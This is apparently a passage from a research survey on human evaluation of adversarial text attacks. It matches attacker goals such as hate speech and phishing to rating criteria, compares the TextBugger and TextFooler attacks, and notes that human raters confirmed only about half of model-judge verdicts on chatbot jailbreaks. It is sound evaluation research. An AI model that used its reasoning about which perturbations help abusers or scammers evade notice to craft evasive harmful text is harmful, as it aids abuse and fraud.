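| Altered text | What the writer needs | Ratings that matter most | Ratings that matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | The target still reads it as an insult | Whether readers find it hateful | Fluency, suspiciousness |
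| Phishing or other spam | The recipient understands and trusts it | Clarity and suspiciousness, judged by likely recipients | Similarity to the original |
| Plagiarised essay | The teacher sees a sound essay in normal English | Meaning, grammar, suspiciousness in an academic setting | Whether edits are small |
| Review that hides the writer's gender | The review still says what the writer meant | Closeness to the original | Label preservation, since no edit changes the writer's gender |

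Which attack looks better can depend on the criterion raters use. The *Adversarial GLUE* raters judged only the label, and they passed film reviews altered by TextBugger about twice as often as those altered by TextFooler. But in the suspicion survey by Tonni and colleagues, raters found typing errors from an attack similar to TextBugger more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms. Typing errors might therefore work better for someone posting abuse, who only needs to be understood, while synonyms might work better for a scammer, who also needs to avoid suspicion.

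If several criteria matter, researchers need to know how many examples meet all of them. In the 378-person study, participants gave adversarial examples the correct label 71.86% of the time and believed that a person had written them 39.67% of the time. From these figures alone, the share of answers meeting both conditions could be anywhere from 12% to 40%. It would be 29% if the two judgements were independent, but an unclear text may well fail both. For unaltered texts, the corresponding range is 67% to 79%. Researchers should be able to count the exact shares from the published answers.

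### Cheaper checks in recent work

Having people rate every example is expensive. At 8 to 20 cents an answer, five votes cost $0.40 to $1.00 per text. At the pass rates above, each film review kept in *Adversarial GLUE* would have cost about $0.90, and each MultiNLI pair about $3.40.

Recent studies have used checks that take less work, such as HTEB's pass mark for each kind of rewriting. *Q-FAKER (2025)* tests its attack on Advbench but measures quality by encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. Chen and colleagues had placed perplexity and grammar second.

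*A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* used human ratings to check attacks on chatbots. These attacks succeed when they get a harmful answer, and a model judge often decides whether they did. People rated answers that a judge had already counted as harmful on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and a rating of 3 or more confirmed the judge's verdict. They confirmed roughly half of the verdicts. At that rate, a reported success rate of 60% would fall to about 30%. People didn't rate the answers that the judge had called harmless, because most attempts end in a refusal, a heavily hedged reply or irrelevant text. The ratings can therefore only lower an attack's reported success rate, since they don't identify harmful answers that the judge missed.
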